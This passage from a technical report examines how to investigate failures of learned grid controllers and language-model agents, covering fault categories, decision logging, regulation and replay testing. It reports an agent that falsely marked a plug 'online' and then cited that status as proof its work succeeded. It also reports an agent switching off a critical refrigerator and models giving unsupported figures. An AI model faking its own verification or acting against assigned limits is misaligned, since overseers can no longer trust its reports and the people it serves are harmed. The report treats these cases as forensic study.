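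An investigator would look in the records for commands from the two controllers that alternate or cancel each other. Simulating each controller separately would show no fault, so the test has to include both.

### An undocumented update

Operators may replace a policy, retrain it or change the software around it without recording the change. The controller's behaviour then shifts on a particular date, although the grid, the hardware and the written limits stay the same.

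No known grid experiment tests this fault. The closest evidence comes from Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators*. They simulated power outages in a home managed by language models, using nine models and 810 runs. They ran each model with a short set of written instructions and with a longer set produced by an optimization program, and kept its tools the same.

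With the longer instructions, one model, Qwen3.8-27B, met 62 percent of critical demand during the outage, down from 84 percent, while the charge left in the car battery rose from 20 to 28 percent. Six of the nine models made a similar trade between critical devices and stored energy. The researchers changed the instructions deliberately and recorded the change. If someone had changed them without telling anyone, an investigator who checked only the model file would have found nothing different.

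### The operator's decision

When a controller only advises, a person's decision also helps cause the outcome. Tjhay and colleagues describe a possible arrangement in which a dispatcher receives a recommended action with its predicted effect and a confidence level. The dispatcher can then accept it, ask for more information or look for an alternative. The researchers' experiment included no dispatchers, so it can't show how often people would reject good advice or accept bad advice.

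A log that contains only the final breaker command can't show whether the operator followed the advice. An investigator would also need to know what the screen showed and how long the operator had to respond. If the screen showed a predicted line loading of 92 percent and the action produced 108 percent, the operator may have been reasonable to accept the advice, and the fault probably lies in the prediction. If a controller sheds load several times a second, nobody could have stepped in, so a finding of "failure to override" would be unfair.

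### Failures of language-model agents

Language-model agents read a description of a problem, call software tools and issue commands. Researchers have begun to sort these agents' failures into categories, but the categories mostly describe the errors that appear in an agent's log, not their causes.

*RestoreBench* (Mansutti, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on simulated grids with so little reactive power that the power flow calculation had no usable solution. The models had to restore one by adjusting generator voltages, transformer taps and capacitors or reactors. On a grid with 89 buses, Claude Opus 5 solved 47.8 percent of 46 cases when it had to submit its whole plan without feedback, and all of them when it could test adjustments in the simulator first. GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 82.6 to 100 percent.

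When an agent ran out of attempts, Mansutti and colleagues sorted the wasted attempts into four categories:

- **Still diverged:** the adjustment was valid, but the calculation still had no solution.
- **Structured-output failure:** the agent did not issue a command in the required format.
- **Invalid action:** the rules did not permit the command.
- **Solved infeasible:** the calculation worked, but the result broke an operating limit.

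Cases that exceeded the time limit were counted separately. Without feedback, most wasted attempts on the 89-bus grid were valid adjustments that did not help. Among agents with tools, most wasted attempts were formatting failures. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, often ended its work without sending any command. On a real grid, an investigator might mistake the missing command for a decision to do nothing.

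The results also suggest that dividing a task can cause failures. When the researchers split the work among three roles played by the same model, DeepSeek's success rate fell from 63.0 to 15.2 percent, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 97.8 to 87.0 percent. They ran each configuration only once per case, so small differences are weak evidence, but DeepSeek's drop is large. The success test leaves out bus voltages, which the researchers report separately, so a controller trained to pass the test could learn to ignore voltages.

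In the smart-home tests, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez found six categories of failure: inaction, unchecked assumptions, rules applied in the wrong phase of the outage, trouble finding or using tools, departures from the assigned role, and unsafe actions. One model responded to a disaster alert by starting to write a software bug report. Another switched off a refrigerator that was labelled critical.

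The most troubling case for an investigator involved a television plug that had not reconnected after the outage. GPT-5-mini changed the plug's recorded status to "online" and later used that status to verify its work. The controller had created the wrong input itself, so its log would have been consistent throughout, and only an independent check of the plug would have revealed the error.

The numbers in an agent's report need the same kind of check. Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, warn that language models can give plausible figures that no calculation supports. An investigator can look for figures that match no tool output. The paper's own agent, which relied on conventional power flow software, repaired 17 of 39 simulated contingency cases.

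### How the faults fit today's cause codes

NERC's misoperation codes apply only to protection, so the table lists the code that would come closest if the same fault occurred in a learned relay.

| Fault | Closest code | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions outside the training range | Other/explainable | **No counterpart**, only a catch-all |
| Reward that omits something | Design errors | **No counterpart**, because the code concerns drawings and equipment |
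| Simulator that differs from the grid | Incorrect settings | Partial, because the code covers settings based on a wrong grid model |
| Wrong or late inputs | AC system, or communication failures | Good |
| Error in surrounding code | Logic errors, or relay failures/malfunctions | Good |
| Interaction between controllers | Incorrect settings | Partial, because the code covers poor coordination between relays |
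| Undocumented update | As-left personnel error | Partial, if a person installed it |
| Operator's override or failure to override | None | **No counterpart** |

The codes fit best when the fault lies outside the learned part of the controller. For example, a bad voltage signal is the same fault whether it reaches a neural network or a conventional relay. They fit worst when the policy did what its training led it to do, or when a person made the final decision.

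Published statistics can merge categories that the codes keep separate. Tripwire's summary of NERC's 2019 reliability report gives a combined share of 30 percent for errors in settings, logic and design. From a total like that, a reader could not tell a wrong simulator from a bad reward or a programming mistake.

### No public case from a real grid

As of early December 2026, there is no known public investigation that attributes a real grid disturbance to a learned controller.

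When data centres disconnect from the grid, a learned controller is not necessarily at fault, even if the data centres run AI. On July 22, 2026, a large amount of load abruptly disconnected from the PJM grid, and sensors recorded voltage disturbances as far away as Chicago. *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, 2026) placed the centre of the event in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, and reported that the cause was unknown. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) later attributed the loss of 3 gigawatts to data centres.

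In November 2026, US Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin passed on a technology expert's suggestion that AI might be behind a series of failures in aviation, banking and Microsoft services (Edwards, *DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages*). None of these failures was on the power grid, and Mullin was not reporting the finding of an investigation. *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages* (Kitson, 2026) describes officials trying to counter speculation about the cause.

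The lack of a known case is weak evidence that learned controllers are safe, because few, if any, act on live transmission grids without approval. The misoperation rules also would not require anyone to investigate most of those that did. Almost all the evidence about their faults therefore comes from simulation.

Simulation is good at showing that a fault can cause a failure, because researchers can change one thing and hold the rest constant. It can't show how often the fault would occur in service. Tjhay and colleagues set the probability of a new sensor fault at between 20 and 100 percent per step, so their survival figures don't predict how a policy would perform with a particular utility's sensors. Simulation also can't reveal failures that depend on something the simulator leaves out. Grid2Op usually advances in five-minute steps, while the decisive trips in the Iberian blackout took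 seconds. Good results in simulation may not carry over to real grids. *RL2Grid* (2025), which researchers and grid operators built as a more realistic test, reports that existing methods struggle with uncertainty, long time horizons and hard physical limits.

A simulation also cannot establish what happened in a particular event. An investigator might reproduce a blackout by feeding the policy a false voltage of 1.040, but a missing training case or an overactive safety layer might reproduce it equally well. To identify the cause, the investigator needs to know the voltage the controller actually received and the action the policy proposed.

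## What a learned controller would have to log

A fault recording would show that the voltage at a substation reached 1.060 per unit, but not which voltage a learned controller received or which action its policy proposed. That information belongs in a decision record, the stored data needed to establish what the controller received, computed, proposed and did at one moment. An engineer can work out what the record should contain by following one decision from the measurement to the breaker and noting each point where information can change or be lost.

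### From measurement to breaker

Suppose the voltage at substation A was 1.060 and the controller left A's reactor off. A sensor measured the voltage, and a communication link carried the reading to a control centre. Conventional code scaled the reading and placed it in a list with thousands of others. The policy used the list to score each available action, and a safety layer checked the action with the highest score. Software then sent any command the action called for, and the breaker either moved or didn't. The table gives example entries for one possible version of this event.

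| Field | Example entry | Question that nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Observation as received | Voltage at A: 1.040 | Did the policy work from the grid's real voltage? |
| Age and quality flag of each input | 38 seconds old, flag "good" | Was the reading wrong, or correct but out of date? |
| Internal memory | 128 numbers from the previous decision | Did earlier conditions affect this action? |
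| Random seed | None, because the highest score always wins | Did the action depend on chance? |
| Policy and software versions | Policy 4.2, input code 1.9 | Which controller was running? |
| Scores of the rejected actions | A's reactor 0.35, B's reactor 0.03 (no action scored 0.62) | Was the right action available, and how close did it come? |
| Proposed action | No action | Did the error begin in the policy or after it? |
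| Changes made by the safety layer | None | Which check blocked or replaced the action? |
| Command sent | None | Did an order leave the controller? |
| Equipment's response | Reactor breaker stayed open | Did the breaker carry out the order, and did the voltage change as expected? |
| What the operator saw and did | Screen showed 1.040, no response | Could the operator have noticed the problem? |

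An investigator who compares this record with the recorded 1.060 can see that the policy was using an old reading, perhaps because the link froze and the software kept repeating the last value. If the record didn't include the input's age, a badly calibrated sensor could also explain the mismatch, and a crew might replace a working sensor.

The controller should log the observation as the policy receives it, after all scaling and sorting. If engineers rebuild it later from the control centre's archive, they may leave out the error they are looking for, such as a list of measurements that has moved down one place. The log also has to keep every digit, because rounding an input can change a close decision. The controller has to log both the time of each measurement and the time its message arrived, on a clock that agrees with the grid's recorders, so that engineers can calculate the input's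 age.

Internal memory matters because some policies carry numbers forward from one decision to the next:

h(t) = g(h(t−1), o(t))

a(t) = π(h(t))

Here o is the observation, h the memory and a the action, and g and π are parts of the trained network. An investigator who has o(t) but not h(t−1) can't recalculate the action. Rerunning the policy from its last restart would rebuild the memory, but only if no observation since then is missing. Saving the memory at each step takes little storage, since 512 numbers of 4 bytes each take about 2 kilobytes.

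Other policies choose at random, with better actions more likely. A common rule gives action i, with score sᵢ, the probability

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

If A's reactor scores 2, B's scores 1, and there are no other options, the policy picks B's about 27 percent of the time. An investigator needs the seed, the number from which the software generates its random draws, to tell whether a poor action was one of these less likely picks.

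Some controllers have no scores to save. A policy like the one from Jiangsu produces a voltage set point for each power plant directly, without ranking alternatives, so its log should hold the set points before and after the safety layer clips them. A substation-switching controller may have too many options to store a score for each. Keeping the 20 best scores and the score for doing nothing would be a reasonable compromise, although the action that would have prevented the event might rank below those 20. The scores also don't show why the policy ranked an action highly.

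A learned controller would also have to log its decisions to do nothing, because a breaker log has no entry for a reactor that stayed off. If the controller writes a numbered record for every decision, an investigator can tell whether the policy selected no action, the program had crashed, or a gate never ran the policy.

For a language-model agent, the observation includes all the text it received and the output of every software tool it called. The log should also identify who or what wrote each value. In the smart-home tests, this would have exposed the false plug status that GPT-5-mini recorded and then relied on.

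### What to archive once

Some evidence, such as a network's weights, changes only when engineers install a new version of the controller. An investigator needs the weights to rerun the policy, but copying them into every decision record would be wasteful. The record should instead identify each file by its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. The hash almost certainly changes if even one weight does. This makes it more reliable than a label such as "4.2", which someone can reuse for a different file.

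The archive has at least five parts:

- **Weights** allow engineers to run the policy that was in service.
- **Training data** can show whether the policy had met similar conditions.
- **Reward code** can show whether the training penalised the harm that occurred.
- **The simulator version**, with its grid model, lets engineers check whether the policy learned the wrong effects of its actions.
- **Test results** can show what the owner knew before installing the policy, so the owner should keep the failed tests as well.

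The log would also have to include the input code, the safety layer's settings and the list of permitted actions. Dvorackova (2026) argues in *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack* that AI systems in general are hard to reproduce because their behaviour depends on data and configurations as well as on the model.

For a policy trained by imitation, the training data is an ordinary file. The Jiangsu researchers collected about 20,000 successful examples, each describing the grid with 1,442 numbers. At 4 bytes per number, the grid states would take about 115 MB. In reinforcement learning, the simulator generates the data as training proceeds, so engineers can save the scenarios, code and random seeds instead of every step. That saves space, but regenerating the data years later requires the old software to still run.

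An owner should keep each version for at least as long as any decision record that refers to it. If a policy keeps learning while in service, its weights are evidence that changes over time, so the controller has to save them at every update.

### How much storage it takes

Consider a large controller with 10,000 inputs of 4 bytes each. One observation takes 40 kilobytes. A controller that decides every 4 seconds makes 21,600 decisions a day:

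10,000 × 4 bytes × 21,600 = 864 MB a day

One that decides 30 times a second makes 2,592,000 decisions a day and produces about 104 GB.

| | Every 4 seconds | 30 times a second |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 864 MB | 104 GB |
| 20 days | 17 GB | 2.1 TB |
| Six months | 158 GB | 19 TB |

These figures cover only the input values. Adding a 4-byte age and a 1-byte quality flag to each input raises its size from 4 bytes to 9, so the faster controller would produce about 233 GB a day.

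In practice, engineers could store much less. If the measurements refresh only every 4 seconds, a controller that decides 30 times a second uses most of them about 120 times. Storing each new reading once, with its arrival time, brings the input values back down to 864 MB a day, and an investigator can still rebuild the observation for any decision. Local controllers have far fewer inputs. One with 50 inputs and 30 decisions a second would produce about 518 MB a day even if it logged every input at every decision.

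### Triggered recording and slow events

The controller can also save space by working like a fault recorder. It keeps the last few minutes in a temporary buffer and saves them permanently only when triggered by an event, such as a breaker opening or the safety layer blocking an action. For the faster controller, saving the five minutes before and the five minutes after a trigger takes 720 MB of input values. Ten such events a day would take 7.2 GB, compared with 104 GB for continuous recording.

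This works well for a sudden failure but can miss the important decisions in a slow one. Suppose the voltage rises steadily from 1.02 to 1.06 per unit over 40 minutes, and recording is set to start at 1.05. Recording then starts at minute 30, and the five-minute buffer reaches back to minute 25, when the voltage was already 1.045. The controller has lost its records of the first 25 minutes, when it could have switched in a reactor. The build-up to the 2025 blackout in Spain also lasted far longer than five minutes.

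Some harm never sets off a trigger. The ISO New England experiment produced a policy that moved transformer switches far more often than necessary, but no single movement was abnormal. Engineers would need months of records to see the pattern. Designers also set triggers for the failures they expect, and those expectations are a poor guide to how a policy that nobody fully understands will fail.

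A mixed scheme avoids most of this loss. The controller could keep full observations for 20 days, the retention period in NERC's newer recorder standard, and preserve them for longer after a trigger or an investigator's request. It could also keep a short record of every decision for a year or more, with the versions, the proposed action, the command and a few dozen important inputs. At 400 bytes per decision, the short records would take up about 1 GB a day for the faster controller and 9 MB for the slower one. Investigators could not rerun the policy from the short records alone, but they could use them to detect a gradual change in its behaviour.

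### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, will make some logging compulsory. Annex III classes AI systems intended as safety components in the supply of electricity as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications and support monitoring of the system in use, according to the copy of the law in Mishcon's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop such systems or put them into service under their own name, to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

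That is much longer than the 10 or 20 days in NERC's recorder standards, but Article 12 is far less specific about content. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification. According to record-keeping guidance from aai-institute, the Act leaves the choice of data to be based on the system's purpose and a risk assessment. The guidance also connects Article 12 with unique identifiers for datasets and training runs, which would help link a decision to its archive. A provider might still argue that a log of commands and error messages is enough, even though an investigator could not rerun a decision from it.

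The logging duties for Annex III systems do not apply until December 2, 2027, because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2, 2026. The regulation also changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system used only for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation or automation doesn't qualify, unless its malfunction would endanger health and safety.

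A learned load-shedding controller probably meets this definition, because its purpose is to prevent a wider blackout. A voltage controller installed to reduce energy losses is harder to classify. The provider could call it performance optimisation, but a wrong action could contribute to a blackout that endangers people. The wording seems to favour including a controller with that much influence over the grid, although a small one with tightly limited actions might fall outside it.

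Controllers in service before December 2, 2027 are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. More units of the same type can enter service after that date without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. The amendment doesn't settle whether retraining a policy on new data counts as a significant design change. If retraining doesn't count, a company could keep replacing a controller's weights for years without losing the exemption. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

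Article 73 separately requires providers to report serious incidents. According to the law firm Freshfields, these include incidents that cause death, serious harm to health, or "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. Providers must report such a disruption within two days of becoming aware of it. That is too short to analyse a complex blackout, so the first report would mostly record the facts. The word "irreversible" could exclude a blackout that ends within hours, unless someone dies or suffers serious harm.

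Article 73 has applied since August 2, 2026, but the 2026 amendment postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so it is unclear whether a grid controller's provider has any reporting duty before December 2027. Providers that already report under equivalent EU rules have a narrower duty. In *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the Commission invited comments on how the reporting rules interact.

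### Guidance from CISA and its partners

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 3, 2025) is the closest guidance to a logging specification for grid controllers. Operational technology means the systems that monitor or control physical equipment. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote the document with the NSA, the FBI and security agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Following it is voluntary.

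CISA advises owners to inventory their AI components and log the inputs and outputs of each. Owners should be able to trace AI decisions for forensic analysis, and the logs should identify the AI separately from people and other machines. If an operator and a learned controller can both open the same breaker, investigators can then tell which of them sent the order.

The guidance's most detailed example of an audit trail is for a maintenance tool that only reads data. Its log contains "all AI system operating data", including time stamps, inputs and outputs. That phrase could cover memory, random seeds and rejected scores, but CISA doesn't name them. Inputs and outputs may be enough for a tool that recommends replacing a generator part next month. But a controller with a safety layer has at least two outputs, the proposed action and the final command, and an investigator couldn't tell whether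 they differed if the log kept only one.

CISA also acknowledges that a robust audit trail of AI decisions may be hard to produce. It recommends limiting active AI control that has no human involvement, partly because problems can escalate before operators notice them. In *CISA's AI Guidance to Power Plants*, Wills passes the main points on to plant operators, including the advice to monitor inputs and outputs and keep audit logs.

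### What utilities do now

There is little public evidence about what utilities log. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, an article for the trade publication Utility Dive, Wilden (2026) quotes an expert who believes that most utilities would be unable to reconstruct an AI system's inputs, its actions and the reasons for them. This is one person's judgement, and the article is mainly about forecasting and maintenance, so it can't show how a utility would log a controller that operates equipment. It also reports that outputs nobody can audit are holding back wider use of AI, which gives utilities a commercial reason to keep better records.

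New York may soon produce firmer evidence. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that the state's Public Service Commission opened an inquiry on September 17, 2026, and ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days. The utilities must also disclose their AI policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with accepted governance frameworks. The lists could reveal whether any New York utility uses a learned controller. Regulators would have to choose a past decision and ask for its records to find out whether the utility could reconstruct it.

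### Cost, confidentiality and security

Storage cost is little reason not to log a central controller's inputs, since one large hard drive can hold 20 days of input values from even the faster system. The surrounding equipment costs more than the drive. Sending 1.2 megabytes a second from a remote site takes nearly 10 megabits per second of network capacity, which an older link may not have. In CISA's example, a maintenance project keeps data collection below 80 percent of network bandwidth. Storing the full log beside the controller and sending only the short records avoids most of that traffic.

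Logging must not delay the controller either, so the software would normally write to fast temporary memory first and to disk afterwards. If the blackout under investigation also cuts power to the controller, the last few seconds of the log could be lost. The logging equipment therefore needs a battery, which adds to the cost at every site.

Confidentiality is harder to handle because several companies may own the evidence. A manufacturer may regard the weights and reward code as trade secrets, while a utility's measurements can reveal when a factory is running. Piernot argues in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that under EU law, the organisation that has to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. A utility that buys a controller could easily be in that position. The Spanish investigation shows how hard it can be to obtain data from other companies after the event,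 so the purchase contract should settle access in advance. For example, an independent third party could hold the weights and training material and release them to investigators after a serious disturbance.

Security is the strongest objection to this logging, especially to collecting everything in one place. CISA warns that attackers can use centralised operational data to plan more targeted damage. Attackers who also had the policy's weights could test false measurements on a copy until they found the most harmful ones. Tjhay and colleagues trained a program to corrupt a policy's inputs, and it did something similar in simulation.

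This is a reason to separate the evidence, but not to stop recording it. An owner can store the weights separately from the daily logs and restrict access to both. CISA favours one-way transfers out of the control network, so investigators can receive data without creating a path back to the equipment.

The owner also has to protect the logs from alteration, including by its own staff. One method is to give each record a hash that depends on the previous one:

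hashₙ = H(recordₙ, hashₙ₋₁)

If each log record includes a hash of the previous record, changing an old record changes every later hash. If a regulator or other outside party holds a recent hash, an investigator can detect the change even if someone has recalculated the whole chain. The hashes can't show whether the data were correct when the controller wrote them, so the investigator still has to compare the log with independent recordings from the grid.

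## Replaying a decision and testing alternatives

Suppose a learned controller switches out a 200 Mvar reactor, the voltage jumps and nearby generators trip. The decision record shows that the controller received a 20-second-old voltage reading of 0.98 per unit. A fault recorder at the substation shows that the true voltage was 1.07. The old reading is an obvious possible cause, but engineers can't tell from these two values alone whether it changed the controller's choice, or whether another choice would have kept the generators connected. They can test both questions by running the controller again.

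### Three tests

A policy's action a depends on the observation o, the memory h carried over from earlier decisions, and any random numbers ξ:

a = π(o, h, ξ)

The grid's next state s' depends on its present state s, the action, and outside influences w, such as a cloud passing over a solar plant:

s' = f(s, a, w)

A replay runs the archived policy on the recorded o, h and ξ and compares the result with the recorded action. It needs no model of the grid. A match shows that the archive and the record are enough to account for the action, but not that the action was good.

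In a changed-input replay, engineers substitute a different observation o' and calculate a' = π(o', h, ξ) to see whether the change would have altered the decision. They have to keep the random numbers ξ the same, because otherwise a different action might be due to chance.

A counterfactual replay also simulates the grid's response, f(s, a', w). The policy receives its next observation from the simulated state and acts again, and the simulation continues until the engineers can see whether the generators trip. This is the only one of the three that applies the but-for test to the outcome, and the only one that errors in the grid model can affect.

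If a communication link froze, every reading from that substation was 20 seconds old, so the engineer should correct them all. Correcting only the voltage would give the policy a combination of readings that never existed on the grid, and the policy may respond oddly to it. Old readings may also have affected the policy's memory, h. If the policy decides every four seconds, up to five earlier decisions may have used old readings, so the engineer should rerun those decisions with correct values to rebuild h.

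### Why an exact replay can fail

Computers usually store a neural network's numbers with limited precision and round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic,

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

The first line loses the 1 because the format can't store 100,000,001. Each layer of a network adds up many products, and a parallel processor splits these sums into pieces that it can combine in different orders.

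Repeating a calculation on the same graphics processor (GPU) usually gives the same result. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that software libraries select their routines partly according to the chip, and that successive generations of Nvidia chips round differently inside their matrix units. A replay on a newer machine may therefore differ slightly from the original calculation.

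Shared servers add another source of variation, which matters for language-model agents. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab identified this as a frequent reason the same request gets different answers, according to *The Token Not Taken* (2026). Saving the random seed does not help, because the seed controls only the deliberate randomness in choosing words. Moving to ordinary processors would not help either, according to the lab's research as quoted by Willison (2025). One remedy is to use routines whose results don't depend on the batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding such routines to a language-model server. A utility that runs a small policy on its own computer, one decision at a time, avoids the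 problem.

*INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra, 2026) reports the closest experiment to a substation device. The researchers ran a small image classifier on four Raspberry Pi boards with three processor designs. With the standard software backend, all four boards gave identical outputs for 1,000 images. Changing only the backend on one board changed all 1,000 outputs but none of the predicted labels. On average, about 15 of the 23 bits that store a number's fraction still agreed.

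A difference of that size hardly matters if the action is a voltage set point, because the set point moves by a similarly tiny amount. If the policy picks from a list, the same difference can reverse the choice. Let s₁ and s₂ be the two highest scores, and let ε be the largest rounding difference in either one. The order can reverse only if

s₁ − s₂ ≤ 2ε

For a score near 0.5, agreement in 15 digits limits ε to about 0.000015. If "leave the reactor in" scores 0.62 and "switch it out" scores 0.35, rounding cannot reverse their order. If they score 0.480012 and 0.480001, the gap is only 0.000011, and two computers could choose opposite actions from the same inputs. Such near-ties should be rare, but Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra cite earlier research in which deliberately constructed inputs near a boundary received different labels on different processors. In a language model, near-ties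 can occur at every word. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that small numerical differences can change the next word when the top probabilities are close, and one changed word can lead to a different command.

Engineers should therefore compare the scores as well as the actions. If the replayed action differs and the recorded scores were almost tied, rounding is a plausible explanation. If the scores were far apart, the record is probably missing something, such as the right policy version. *DiFR* (2025) makes a similar distinction for language models. A checker can require an exact match when the routines are deterministic and the model, software and device are the same, but otherwise it has to allow a tolerance. An owner would therefore benefit from keeping a spare unit for replays, with the same processor and software as the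 one in service.

The owner also needs to know which software actually ran. In one of Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra's trials, the program accepted their request for one backend without an error, then used another. They discovered this only because they logged the backend in use during each run.

They also converted the classifier to 8-bit integers, which made its outputs identical on every board and with either backend. Two larger image networks also gave identical outputs on two of the boards' processors. Integer addition gives the same answer in any order, as long as the totals stay within the range the processor can store. One common instruction on some Intel-type processors can exceed that range, so the result doesn't apply to all hardware. Converting a policy to integers can also change its actions, so engineers would have to do it before they test and install the policy, not after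 an event.

If the policy's memory h is lost, no choice of hardware can restore it. An engineer can still run the policy with many memory states saved under similar conditions. If they all lead to the same action, the loss probably doesn't matter; otherwise, the replay is inconclusive. Losing the weights is worse, because engineers can't count on recovering the policy by training it again. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites research showing that a one-bit change in a network's starting values can lead to a vastly different network after training.

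### The alarm software that failed in 2003

A replay can also fail if the outcome depended on exactly when each program ran. The best-known example from the grid involved conventional code. On August 14, 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working about two hours before a blackout spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario.

According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the alarm program stalled shortly after 14:14 while processing an alarm, and new data piled up until its input buffers overflowed. At 14:41 the server running it failed. The system automatically moved every program, including the stalled alarm program, to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Staff had restarted the first server by 15:08, and its diagnostics showed all the expected processes running, but the alarms remained frozen.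 Control room staff did not tell the computer staff about the missing alarms until 15:42. A complete shutdown and restart early the next morning cleared the fault.

The fault persisted after the move to a working server because the program's internal state moved with it. A learned controller's memory could carry a problem to a backup in the same way. Restarting the controller might restore service, but it would erase the memory engineers need for a replay, so they should save a copy first.

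Finding out why the program had stalled took about eight weeks, according to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004). The manufacturer, GE Energy, worked through about a million lines of code with FirstEnergy and outside consultants. They found a race condition, an error that appears only when two processes act in a particular order. Both processes had gained permission to write to the same data structure at the same time, which corrupted the data and put the alarm program into an endless loop. This could happen only within a window of milliseconds, and the fault had not appeared in more than three million hours of operation at various customers. To reproduce it, the team had to add delays to the code while feeding in alarms.

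Engineers could read every line of this program and still needed weeks to find the fault. A learned controller has the same kind of code around its policy. For example, one process may update the list of measurements while the policy is reading it, so the policy receives half the old list and half the new one. If the log holds the exact copy that the policy used, a replay will reproduce the action. If a separate process logs the list a few milliseconds later, the log will contain only new values, and the replay may give a different action with no sign of why. Engineers would then have to vary the timing on a copy of the whole system, as GE did. Even if they reproduced the action, they would show only that the timing fault could have caused it.

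### The reactor case

How far the voltage rises when the reactor goes out depends on the short-circuit strength at the substation, a measure of how firmly the rest of the grid holds the voltage there. Suppose it is 5,000 MVA. The rise is then about

ΔV ≈ Q / S = 200 / 5,000 = 0.04 per unit

The voltage rises from 1.07 to about 1.11 per unit, and the generators trip at 1.10. The estimate is slightly rough because a reactor's absorption grows with the square of the voltage (Albustami and Taha, 2025, *The Iberian Blackout*). If the reactor is rated at 200 Mvar at 1.00 per unit, it was absorbing about 229 Mvar at 1.07, and a fuller calculation gives a final voltage of 1.113. If it was absorbing exactly 200 Mvar at 1.07, the final voltage is 1.107, which is also above the trip level.

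A similar problem contributed to the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, although no learned controller was involved. ENTSO-E reports that operators had to disconnect reactors because voltage was low during the earlier oscillations. When the voltage rose at 12:32, only about 58 percent of Spain's reactor capacity was in service, and operators could not connect the rest by hand quickly enough.

In the invented case, engineers run the three tests and also compare the controller with a conventional rule that switches the reactor out whenever the voltage is below 0.99. The table shows the results.

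| Test | Result | Telemetry | Policy | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay with 0.98 | Switches the reactor out | No new evidence, since the fault recorder had already shown the reading was wrong | The archived policy accounts for the action | No evidence about its effect |
| Changed-input replay with 1.07 | Leaves the reactor in | The delay changed the decision | Chooses well here when its data are current | No evidence about its effect |
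| Conventional rule with 0.98 | Switches the reactor out | The old reading would have misled a readable controller too | The error is not peculiar to a learned policy | No evidence about its effect |
| Counterfactual replay with 1.07 | Voltage stays below 1.10 and the generators stay connected | Current data would have prevented the trip | Its choice with current data would have avoided the trip | Switching the reactor out was a but-for cause of the trip |

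Together, these results point to the telemetry. Replacing the policy with the conventional rule would not have prevented the event.

They don't fully rule out a fault in the policy, however, because it may have had inputs that the rule lacked, such as current readings from neighbouring substations or the age of each reading. Engineers can change the reading's age from 20 seconds to 2 and run the policy again. If its scores stay the same, the age made no difference to this decision. They can also raise the voltage in small steps from 0.98 to see where the action changes. A policy that leaves the reactor in at 1.07 but switches it out at 1.06 has a defect, even though that defect didn't cause this event.

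If the policy had switched the reactor out even with up-to-date readings, the delay would not have changed the decision. The telemetry would still need repair, but investigators would have to examine the policy's training.

### Estimating outside influences

The last row of the table depends on what else was happening on the grid. Suppose the generators' relays wait half a second before they trip, and in that time the fault recorder shows a voltage of 1.118 instead of the expected 1.11. The extra 0.008 may have come from a solar plant that was reducing its output and therefore absorbing less reactive power. This is the outside influence w, and it would have been there whatever the controller did. With the reactor left in, the voltage would have reached about

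1.07 + 0.008 = 1.078

and the generators would have stayed connected. But if the recorder had shown 1.145, w would have been 0.035. The voltage would have reached 1.105 even with the reactor in, and the generators would have tripped anyway. The policy, the old reading and the action are the same in both versions, yet switching the reactor out is a but-for cause of the trip only in the first.

Engineers therefore have to estimate w before they change the action, by finding a value that makes the simulator reproduce the recorded result from the recorded state and action. Then they substitute the new action and keep that value of w. *World Models* (2026), a survey of learned simulators, stresses that the actual and imagined versions must share the same inferred conditions. A simulation with typical weather and demand would show what usually happens rather than what would have happened that day.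 *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) applies the same procedure to a language-model controller. Its method infers the outside influences from the record, reruns the agent with a different instruction, and simulates the environment's response to the agent's new actions.

The estimate has to leave out anything the action caused. The generator trips were a response to the high voltage, so the simulator should calculate whether they happen. An engineer who feeds the recorded trips into the simulation as fixed events will get the same loss of generation whatever the controller does, and will wrongly conclude that the action had no effect.

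Sometimes the records give only the probability of a failure after each action. Suppose that in similar conditions, generators trip 40 percent of the time when the controller switches the reactor out and 10 percent of the time when it leaves the reactor in. This time it switched the reactor out and they tripped. If every occasion that would cause a trip with the reactor in would also cause one with it out, the chance that they would have tripped anyway is 10/40, or 25 percent. If no occasion would cause a trip both ways, the chance is zero. More records can't settle which assumption is right, because no single occasion shows the results of both actions.

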